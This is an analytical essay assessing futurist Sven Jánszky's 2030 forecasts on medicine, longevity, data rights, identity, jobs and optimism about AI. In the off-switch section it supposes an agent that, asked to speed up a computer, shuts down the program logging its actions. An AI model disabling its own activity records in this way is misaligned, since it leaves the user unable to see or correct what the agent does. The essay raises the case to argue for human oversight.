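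Replacement organs are further along. Jánszky expected them around 2037. Surgeons have begun transplanting organs from pigs that scientists have genetically edited so that the human immune system does not attack the organ at once. In January 2025 a team in Boston gave Tim Andrews a pig kidney, which worked for 271 days before they had to remove it. Formal trials began later in 2025. Printing an organ from living cells is much harder, because thick tissue dies without a fine network of blood vessels. Researchers in Tel Aviv printed a heart the size of a rabbit's in 2019, but it couldn't pump.

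Pig kidneys could well meet the 2037 date. Around 2020, however, Jánszky expected that within ten years everyone would be able to afford the 3D-printed hearts in the handout and small genetic changes that cure diseases. Two years later he had moved organs to the late 2030s and affordable gene repair to the 2050s. These dates are more realistic, but they leave little of his original forecast for 2030.

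### Medical food

In *2030*, a successor to the Thermomix, a German kitchen appliance that weighs, chops and cooks, makes medical food. According to the handout, the machine adjusts every meal using live data from its owner's body. 5 Sterne Redner's *Food and Shopping* sums up Jánszky's hopes for such food as a promise that disease will no longer be a matter of fate.

Jánszky told Wagner that medical food would be ready for the market in five years, which means 2027. His slides from January 2023 and from about 2025 each put the mass market five years away too. Some of the parts exist, such as wearable blood sugar sensors and apps that suggest what to eat. But a 2024 trial of a personalised diet programme from the company ZOE, with 347 American adults, found only modest benefits after 18 weeks. Triglycerides, a type of blood fat, fell somewhat more than with standard advice, while "bad" cholesterol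 showed no clear difference.

Adjusting food to one person's body can work extremely well. Babies with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, cannot break down one component of protein, and a special diet started soon after birth protects them from severe brain damage. Doctors know which substance to measure, what harm it causes and which diet prevents that harm, but they know much less about how an ordinary dinner affects a healthy person's risk of dementia.

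Eating less may matter more than eating personalised food. A researcher told TÜV Nord (2022) that mice fed once a day, on 60 per cent of their normal food, lived up to 40 per cent longer, but that clinical trials in people were still needed. Drugs that reduce appetite have brought the biggest recent change in how people eat for their health, but they are not among Jánszky's five technologies. In a trial published in 2023, one of these drugs, semaglutide, cut heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20 per cent among overweight people with heart disease.

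### When more data means more alarms

Jánszky's argument that people can predict and improve whatever they measure has a particular weakness in medicine. Suppose 1,000 people take a test for a condition that 1 per cent of them have, and the test is right 90 per cent of the time for both sick and healthy people. 9 of the 10 sick people will test positive, but so will 99 of the 990 healthy ones. Only 9 of the 108 people who test positive, or about one in twelve, are therefore ill.

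With a better test, one that is 99 per cent accurate, there would be only about 20 alarms, half of them true. But false alarms become common again when a phone watches for many conditions. A healthy person who takes twenty independent tests, each 90 per cent accurate, has an 88 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Each alarm can lead to worry, further scans and sometimes surgery.

Even a correct alarm doesn't always help the patient. After South Korean doctors began offering thyroid ultrasound scans widely, they found fifteen times as much thyroid cancer in 2011 as in 1993, yet deaths from it did not fall. Most of the extra tumours would never have caused harm, but most patients had their thyroids removed. Measuring people reduces illness only if early treatment works better than late treatment and the benefit outweighs the harm to those it doesn't help.

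AI can improve this balance. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read breast scans found 29 per cent more cancers than those without it, with no significant rise in false alarms and 44 per cent less reading work. But breast screening is a much better-defined task than monitoring everything with a phone, and the disease it looks for has an established treatment.

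### Could the average reach 120?

Life expectancy at birth in Germany reached a record 83.6 years for women and 79.1 for men in 2025, according to the Statistisches Bundesamt's *Lebenserwartung bei Geburt für Frauen und Männer im Jahr 2025 auf neue Höchstwerte gestiegen*. The office put the gain over 2024 at just under two months for women and about three for men. At that pace, women's life expectancy would take more than two centuries to reach 120. The comparison is a little unfair to Jánszky because he expects death rates to fall, while the office calculates life expectancy as if they will stay at their 2025 level throughout a newborn's life.

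In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) allowed for falling death rates when they forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries will live. In the country with the longest lives, life expectancy had risen by about 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. If that trend had continued, women born in 1980 would live to 100 on average, and girls born around 2024 would live to 120, which is roughly Jánszky's figure.

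But the trend has slowed. All six forecasting methods gave smaller gains, of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and no group born by 2000 reached an average of 100. More than half of the slowdown comes from deaths before age five, which have become so rare that there is little left to gain. Saving a baby adds about eighty years to the total, compared with only a few for saving an 85-year-old. Andrade and colleagues make no claim about children born after 2000, but those children also cannot repeat the gains their great-grandparents made in infancy.

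S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher in Chicago, reached a harsher conclusion in 2024. He and his colleagues studied the eight countries where people live longest, plus Hong Kong and the United States. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, they put the average chance of reaching 100 at 5.1 per cent for girls and 1.8 per cent for boys. Raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would take a 20 per cent cut in deaths from all causes, and an average of 110 would require eliminating most of today's major causes of death. In Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, Olshansky compared the problem to Whac-a-Mole, because people who survive one disease of old age soon get another. Other experts are far more hopeful, and some expect about half of the children now born in Europe to reach 100, according to *Ethics of a long life*.

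Longevity researchers mostly accept Olshansky's data but dispute what the data imply. Steven Austad, who has bet Olshansky that someone already alive in 2000 will reach 150, calls the study a compelling account of the recent past. Aubrey de Grey objects that the study gives no grounds for calling breakthroughs against ageing implausible. The objection is fair, and Jánszky could make it too, since he predicts new technologies, not an extension of the present trend.

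However, it depends almost entirely on rejuvenation, one of his five technologies. Matt Kaeberlein, another researcher who replied to the study, thinks the average lifespan of a whole population could reach about 100 without treatments that change ageing itself. Gene analysis and better food might help people approach that limit, and new organs would help some patients, but surgeons can't replace an ageing brain. Only rejuvenation could plausibly add the twenty years needed to reach 120, and trials in people have barely begun. The consultancy Z_punkt used the same figure more carefully. It imagined an average of 120 in rich countries in 2070 as a provocative scenario to start a discussion (Bach and Schmitt, 2022, *SciFi Kids*).

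Germany could raise its life expectancy without any of these technologies by catching up with northern Italy. That is a more modest goal than living to 120, but other Europeans have already reached it. In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) compared 450 regions of western Europe from 1992 to 2019. Life expectancy rose fairly steadily in the leading regions, many of them in Spain, Italy and Switzerland. The rise slowed sharply in the regions with the lowest life expectancy, which came to include parts of western Germany. This slowdown was closely linked to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74.

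### What AI has added so far

The strongest argument for Jánszky's optimism is that AI might produce the missing breakthrough. The futurist Ray Kurzweil forecasts that by 2029 medicine will give people back more than a year of life for every year they live, mainly thanks to AI and biological simulations (reported by the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal in November 2026), but Olshansky disagrees.

AI has sped up the search for drugs, but patients still have to take a new drug for long enough to show whether it works. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a protein involved in lung scarring and a molecule, rentosertib, that blocks the protein. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The company announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (September 2026) that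 the first patient had entered a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval. If the trial goes well, the lead investigator expects approval in three to four years.

Treatments against ageing will take longer to arrive because they are harder to test. Nobody can run a trial until its participants turn 120, so researchers have to measure something that happens sooner. In a planned American trial called TAME, about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 would take either metformin, an old diabetes drug, or a placebo for six years, while doctors recorded how soon they developed new age-related diseases. The organisers have spent years looking for funding, because metformin is cheap and no company stands to earn much from a good result.

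## Human control, identity and the case for optimism

Jánszky's title literally means "How much humanity can the future tolerate?", as if the future were fixed and people had to fit into it. Germans use the same verb, *verträgt*, for how much wine someone can take. In his talks and interviews, Jánszky uses the title to raise several more ordinary questions: who decides when software's judgment is better than a person's, what makes people who they are, whether someone with altered genes is still human, and what people will do once machines do the work. He is most specific about work, for which he gives dates, and least specific about control.

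### Shaping a future that nobody can change

Jánszky accepts the loss of gut feeling only if "we humans" shape and control the change. Yet he opens the same keynote handout by dividing everyone's future into an environment, a goal within it and a path to that goal, and writes that nobody can really influence the environment. In April 2025 he told d.velop that neither he nor his audience could change a development driven by large companies and forces beyond their control. The notes to a podcast recorded a month later, Looking Outside's *Longevity* (2025), also report his view that nobody can slow these technologies down, so people must catch up.

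One way to reconcile the two positions is to limit control to personal choices. Jánszky told d.velop that people can determine what they and those close to them make of the development. This is sound advice for many of his listeners. A furniture retailer in Saxony won't stop language models by ignoring them, but she can decide what to use them for. However, this doesn't meet Jánszky's own condition, because people can choose how to respond to a development without controlling it. If people can only adapt, by his own standard they should find the loss of intuition harder to accept than he does.

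Jánszky also concludes too quickly that because one person can't change the future, people acting together can't either. German voters decide elections together, even though no single voter does. Chinese lawmakers changed the environment when they criminalized the business behind his designer-baby forecast. His method assumes this kind of influence too. He interviews executives because their decisions shape the future, yet he tells rooms full of executives that none of them can change it. He could reply that an executive who holds back will lose to a competitor. That is often true, but it supports having rules that bind all the competitors.

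German futures research began with a different attitude. In *Zukünfte. Eine kurze Geschichte der Zukunftsforschung seit 1945*, the historian Elke Seefried (2017) quotes the 1968 founding paper of a Berlin research centre, which rejected the "fatalistic" belief in an inevitable future and called on people to stop being spectators. Old forecasts support the centre's view. In *Techno-Futurismus oder technologischer Humanismus?*, the futures researcher Reinhold Popp (2022) recalls a 1964 Delphi study whose experts expected a research base on the Moon by 1975, but American politicians stopped paying for Moon landings.

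### The off switch and the delete button

Jánszky expects people who want to keep control of their digital lives to look above all for an on/off switch and a "Delete-all-data" button. He thinks the fear of sharing data is fading, so data protection should stop preventing people from sharing their data and instead let them inspect, change and delete it at any time with a few clicks.

Europeans had most of these rights before *2030* came out. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, lets people see, correct and, with exceptions, erase the data a company holds about them. A convenient button would still help, but it couldn't undo everything. If Anna, the washing-machine buyer, has a shop delete her orders, a model already trained on them may keep what it learned, and the shop can still guess her tastes from those of similar customers. Her genome is an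 even harder case, because her sister shares about half of her genetic variants and may have uploaded her own genome.

By 2025 Jánszky had a more interesting criticism of data law. He told d.velop that names and addresses hardly matter to anyone who wants to sell him something or manipulate him. Real-time data, such as his mood during a conversation, and the forecasts AI derives from them matter much more, but he said he could find no protection for either in the GDPR or the EU's AI Act.

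This is wrong as a description of the law. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including a live recording, and its definition of profiling explicitly includes predictions about someone's health, work or movements. In December 2023 the EU's highest court applied the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to credit scores, which forecast whether people will repay. Since February 2025, two months before the interview, the AI Act has banned most software that infers emotions at work and in schools. But the ban doesn't cover customers, so Jánszky's example of a call centre that detects a caller's mood does point to a gap. He is also right that people can hardly object to forecasts they don't know about.

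The off switch has a similar limit, because Anna can turn off her own assistant but not the software that her bank or employer uses to assess her. Turning off her assistant will also put her at a greater disadvantage as shops and public offices come to assume that everyone has one.

Someone also has to notice that a system needs switching off. Suppose Anna asks an agent to speed up her computer, and the agent shuts down the program that records its actions. The off switch still works, but Anna has lost the information she needs to know when to use it. A company can pay staff to watch its agents, but most households have nobody to do this.

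People also have to be able to take over afterwards. In a study of work in 2030, Jánszky describes humans and machines as colleagues. *New trend analysis from 2b AHEAD*, from 5 Sterne Redner, explains that people will show their strengths when something unforeseen happens or the technology makes a mistake. Experience in aviation suggests that this is the hardest job to give them. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little training in flying by hand at that altitude. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Autopilots have still made flying safer overall, but only practice prepares people to take over, and they get very little of it when an assistant is usually right.

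### Identity as a purchase

Jánszky expects people to switch their assistants off regularly, when they shop for something that expresses who they are. He calls this identity management. In the handout, he divides the future market into two parts. In the economy part, which can include excellent and expensive goods, customers want the best quality for the price and leave the calculation to software. In the premium part, they want to prove to friends, colleagues and themselves that they are especially green, sporty, cultured, thrifty or rooted in their region. The middle of the market disappears because it serves neither purpose. Supermarkets become "places of identity" because ordinary groceries are delivered to people's homes.

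This explains behaviour that a purely rational account of shopping can't. Anna may let software choose her washing machine but spend three Saturdays looking for a dress for her sister's wedding. She would be annoyed if someone offered to save her the trouble, because the effort is part of what the dress means to her. A present also loses some of its value if the recipient learns that an assistant picked it.

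The boundary between the two markets is less clear than Jánszky suggests. His own list of identities includes being thrifty, so a proud bargain hunter may want to find the cheapest washing machine herself. Software can also help with self-expression. Every December, millions of Spotify users show who they are by sharing the company's computer-generated summary of their year in music, even though its software recommended some of the songs. An assistant that has learned how its owner "ticks", as Jánszky puts it, should be good at choosing clothes that make the owner look especially environmentally conscious.

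Shopping is too narrow an account of identity. Someone can be a mother, a Catholic, a nurse and a native of Leipzig without buying anything, and a person with no money has as much identity as a rich one. Jánszky emphasised shopping because he was writing for companies. He took a broader view with d.velop, saying that people freed from earning a living could give more time to relationships, personal development and spiritual questions, and so become "more human again".

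The narrowness matters because the handout also gives people assistants for their careers and for raising their children. Choices about work and children shape a person more than buying a premium handbag does. A mother who follows an assistant's good advice on every quarrel between her children may handle each one better, but she learns less about her children and about herself. For assistants to leave room for identity, parents need a reason to switch them off at home as well as when they shop.

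### Nature, technology and what counts as human

Jánszky concedes in the handout that a leap in intelligence does not automatically bring progress in humaneness, and that not everything that seems useful also seems human. New technology may therefore solve some of humanity's biggest problems by 2030 while threatening our idea of what a human being is.

Jánszky expects the resulting conflict to become a struggle between the world's last two ideologies. He defines naturalism as the belief that humanity should submit to nature to restore a humane balance, and technologism as the belief that only data, algorithms and technology can correct nature's unfairness according to the ideals of liberty, equality and fraternity.

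The wording favours the technologists, who get the motto of the French Revolution, while few people would describe their own view as submission. The disagreement is still real. Parents who learn that their child will inherit a painful disease do face an unfairness of nature, and "leave it alone" is a poor answer. But most people don't belong to either camp. A farmer can reject pesticides and use a milking robot, and many people who want to protect nature install solar panels and heat pumps.

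Popp describes a position that the pair leaves out. Under what he calls technological humanism, high technology serves people within limits they set through public debate and democratic decisions. Popp was too dismissive of AI. In 2022 he called it unrealistic to expect robots about as intelligent as humans by 2040, a judgment that looks much less safe now. His political argument doesn't depend on that forecast, and it becomes more pressing if he was wrong. But it leaves open what a democracy should decide, since a majority could vote for almost anything Jánszky predicts.

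The most serious objection to designing children doesn't fit either camp. In *Die Zukunft der menschlichen Natur* (2001), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas defended the child's freedom, arguing that people whose parents had chosen their genes might no longer see their lives as their own, or see themselves as the equals of those who designed them. One can reply that parents already shape children deeply through school, religion and language. Habermas answered that teenagers can challenge the way they were raised, but can't challenge their genes in the same way.

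In its study of genetics, Jánszky's institute also considers whether genetically modified humans are still human, according to 5 Sterne Redner. With the changes now possible, they plainly are. Every child is born with several dozen mutations that neither parent had, and KJ Muldoon, a baby treated in 2025 to correct a mutation, is as human as he was before. Doubt becomes more reasonable when changes are large enough to affect how someone thinks or whom they can have children with, but even then a person's rights shouldn't depend on their DNA.

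Digital copies raise the harder problem of whether a copy preserves the person. The Looking Outside notes report Jánszky's interest in how AI replicas and links between brains and computers will "preserve our humanity even further". A replica such as the grandpa bot can preserve a man's voice and stories for his family, but nothing suggests that it preserves the man himself, who won't hear what his family tells the bot.

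### When paid work runs short

Work is a larger part of most adults' identity than shopping, and Jánszky expects its role to change completely. In the handout, Germany in 2030 has had full employment for five years, and people are preparing for computers to "finally" take over their work in about 2045. By 2025 he had brought the date forward by a decade. He told d.velop that AI would at first relieve a shortage of workers as the baby boomers retired, but that from 2035 there would no longer be enough paid work for everyone.

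Jánszky expected the shortage to leave about 5 million jobs unfilled in 2025, and he told Wagner that headhunters would call anyone with a halfway decent education every two weeks. The Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the research arm of Germany's federal employment agency, surveys thousands of employers each quarter and also counts vacancies they haven't reported to the agency. Its online magazine, IAB-Forum, reported 1.18 million vacancies for the first quarter of 2025, 1.06 million for the second and 1.03 million for the third. Jánszky's figure was between four and five times as high as these.

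His forecast looks worse if he meant only jobs that employers cannot fill. KOFA (2026), a German centre that studies skilled labour, calculated that about 370,000 vacancies for qualified workers in 2025 had no suitably qualified unemployed person available to fill them. There was no general shortage of people either. *Nur 1,03 Mio. offene Stellen in Deutschland*, a report on the IAB's figures by the employer-funded campaign group INSM, gives 288 registered unemployed people for every 100 vacancies in the third quarter of 2025.

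| | Jánszky's forecast for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unfilled jobs | about 5 million | 1.03 to 1.18 million in the first three quarters |
| Labour market | full employment | nearly 3 million registered unemployed |

Since then the trend has moved further from the forecast. IAB (2026) counted about 952,100 vacancies in the third quarter of 2026. Jobs that were already empty made up 2.2 per cent of employers' total demand for labour, down from a record 4.5 per cent at the end of 2022. Jánszky spoke to Wagner around the time of that record, so he may have mistaken a boom for a lasting trend. A stronger economy could raise the number of vacancies again, and many baby boomers have yet to retire. Jánszky repeated the forecast to d.velop in 2025, now expecting five to six million unfilled posts over the following decade.

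The turn from labour shortage to unemployment that he expects in 2035 is also too sudden. If Germany went from 5 million unfilled jobs in 2034 to 3 million more unemployed people soon afterwards, employers' demand would have to fall by 8 million workers, about one in six of those now employed. AI might reduce demand that much, but it is unlikely to do so all at once. If it takes over tasks gradually, as Jánszky says, the vacancies should shrink year by year, and the great shortage may never arrive.

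Paid work may not run out at all. Machines have replaced many kinds of work before, but they also lowered prices, which left people with money to spend on other things and created new jobs. AI could break this pattern if it can do the new jobs too. In bidt's *SZ interview with sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer* (2025), Pfeiffer says she expects humans to still be ahead of AI in 2035. Even if she is right, not every job would be safe, because an employer may prefer a slightly worse result at a tenth of the cost.

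Jánszky is looking forward to the change. He told d.velop that people might work four hours a day or two days a week and spend the rest on art, sport or spiritual gatherings, and that he has too many projects to get bored. He says little about money. Someone who earns €25 an hour and goes from eight hours a day to four would need €50 an hour to keep the same income. AI could make her productive enough to justify that, but if it can also do her job without her, she has no way to insist on it. The ethicist Peter G. Kirchschläger takes this problem more seriously. Kromp and Gulnerits (2025), in *99 %*, report his view that a world without paid work needs a new model of society, with a basic income and "Society-Time".

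### The case for optimism

In the handout, Jánszky sums up 18 years of his institute's work with "I love the future!" He says the institute's data give no grounds for pessimism and refers doubters to *Factfulness* (2018) by Hans Rosling, a Swedish doctor who taught global health.

The book supports the argument that fear of AI may be exaggerated. According to Rosling, the share of children who died before the age of five fell from 44 per cent in 1800 to 4 per cent in 2016. He also gave nearly 12,000 people in 14 countries a multiple-choice test on trends such as poverty and vaccination. On average they got two of twelve questions right, while random guessing would have given them four. People are therefore consistently too gloomy about progress, not just uninformed. If their feelings about the past mislead them so badly, their feelings about AI deserve some suspicion too. Jánszky adds that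 teachers demonstrated against pocket calculators, which nobody now fears. Patients also die when exaggerated fear delays a useful treatment.

But Rosling thought pessimism was sometimes justified. He called himself a "possibilist" rather than an optimist, and his book, published two years before Covid-19, lists five global risks that people should worry about, including world war, climate change and a pandemic. The long decline in child deaths is also weak evidence about a technology that can act on its own, since earlier technologies couldn't. Some past progress happened because people took a bad forecast seriously. In the 1980s scientists warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. Governments did what Jánszky says nobody can do and agreed to phase them out, and the layer is now recovering.

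Jánszky also argues that how people judge AI depends heavily on their view of humanity. He told d.velop that when people consider the prospect of AI running the economy around 2040, some welcome the free time because they trust other people, while others expect boredom and decay because they distrust them. He told Staufen AG that only about 15 per cent of people have a "growth mindset" and always look for something new.

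Temperament surely has some influence, and Jánszky's point is useful against critics who assume that ordinary people will waste any freedom they get. But he turns questions about risk and power into questions about personality. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that he used to assume researchers would find ways to prevent the dangers of AI once these became visible. During a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014, he saw that a path to machines at least equal to humans might be emerging, and he began to ask how people would keep control of them. Someone who thinks well of humanity can still ask that, just as Anna can trust her neighbours and still want to know who pays her assistant's commission. And someone who distrusts human judges might welcome a computer in court.

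Gerd Leonhard, another futurist on the lecture circuit, is optimistic about AI without being fatalistic. Leonhard (2026), in *Gerd Leonhard Keynote Metafuturo 2026*, expects AI to help prevent disease and free people from routine work, but he rejects the idea that "we have no choice". He wants people to decide where AI needs limits and which decisions must stay in human hands. He told NZZ (2026) that humanity already has enough science and technology to solve most practical problems but fails to cooperate. Leonhard doesn't explain who would set the limits or make companies respect them. He does argue that all citizens should have a share in AI itself, because if AI does the work, good wages may no longer be enough to spread the gains.
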